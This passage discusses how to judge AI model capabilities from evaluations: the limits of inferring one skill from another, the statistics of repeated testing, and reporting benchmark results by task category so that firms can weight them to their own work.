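To infer more than that, we need a reason to link the two tasks in models. One good reason is that earlier models that succeeded at the first task also succeeded at the second when researchers tested both. The fact that the tasks go together in people is a much weaker reason. Mitchell points out that human exams rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has probably learned to apply the law to new cases, while a model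 might pass because it has seen similar questions.

The link is also weaker if a computer can check one task but the other requires judgement. Success at fixing bugs is better evidence that a model can fix other bugs than that it can choose a worthwhile research project.

Testing a model on varied versions of a task is a good way to find unexpected weaknesses. A model that fails 10% of versions has only about a 4% chance of getting 30 random ones right in a row. Thirty successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but equally good evidence that it is below 1% takes about 300. The versions have to resemble the tasks the model will be used for, and each new release has to be tested again.

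In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that providers should report results by category of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work. Suppose a model gets 95% of letters and 65% of accounts right, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The model's overall score is 80%. A firm whose work is nine-tenths letters can expect 92%, but one whose work is nine-tenths accounts can expect only 68%.
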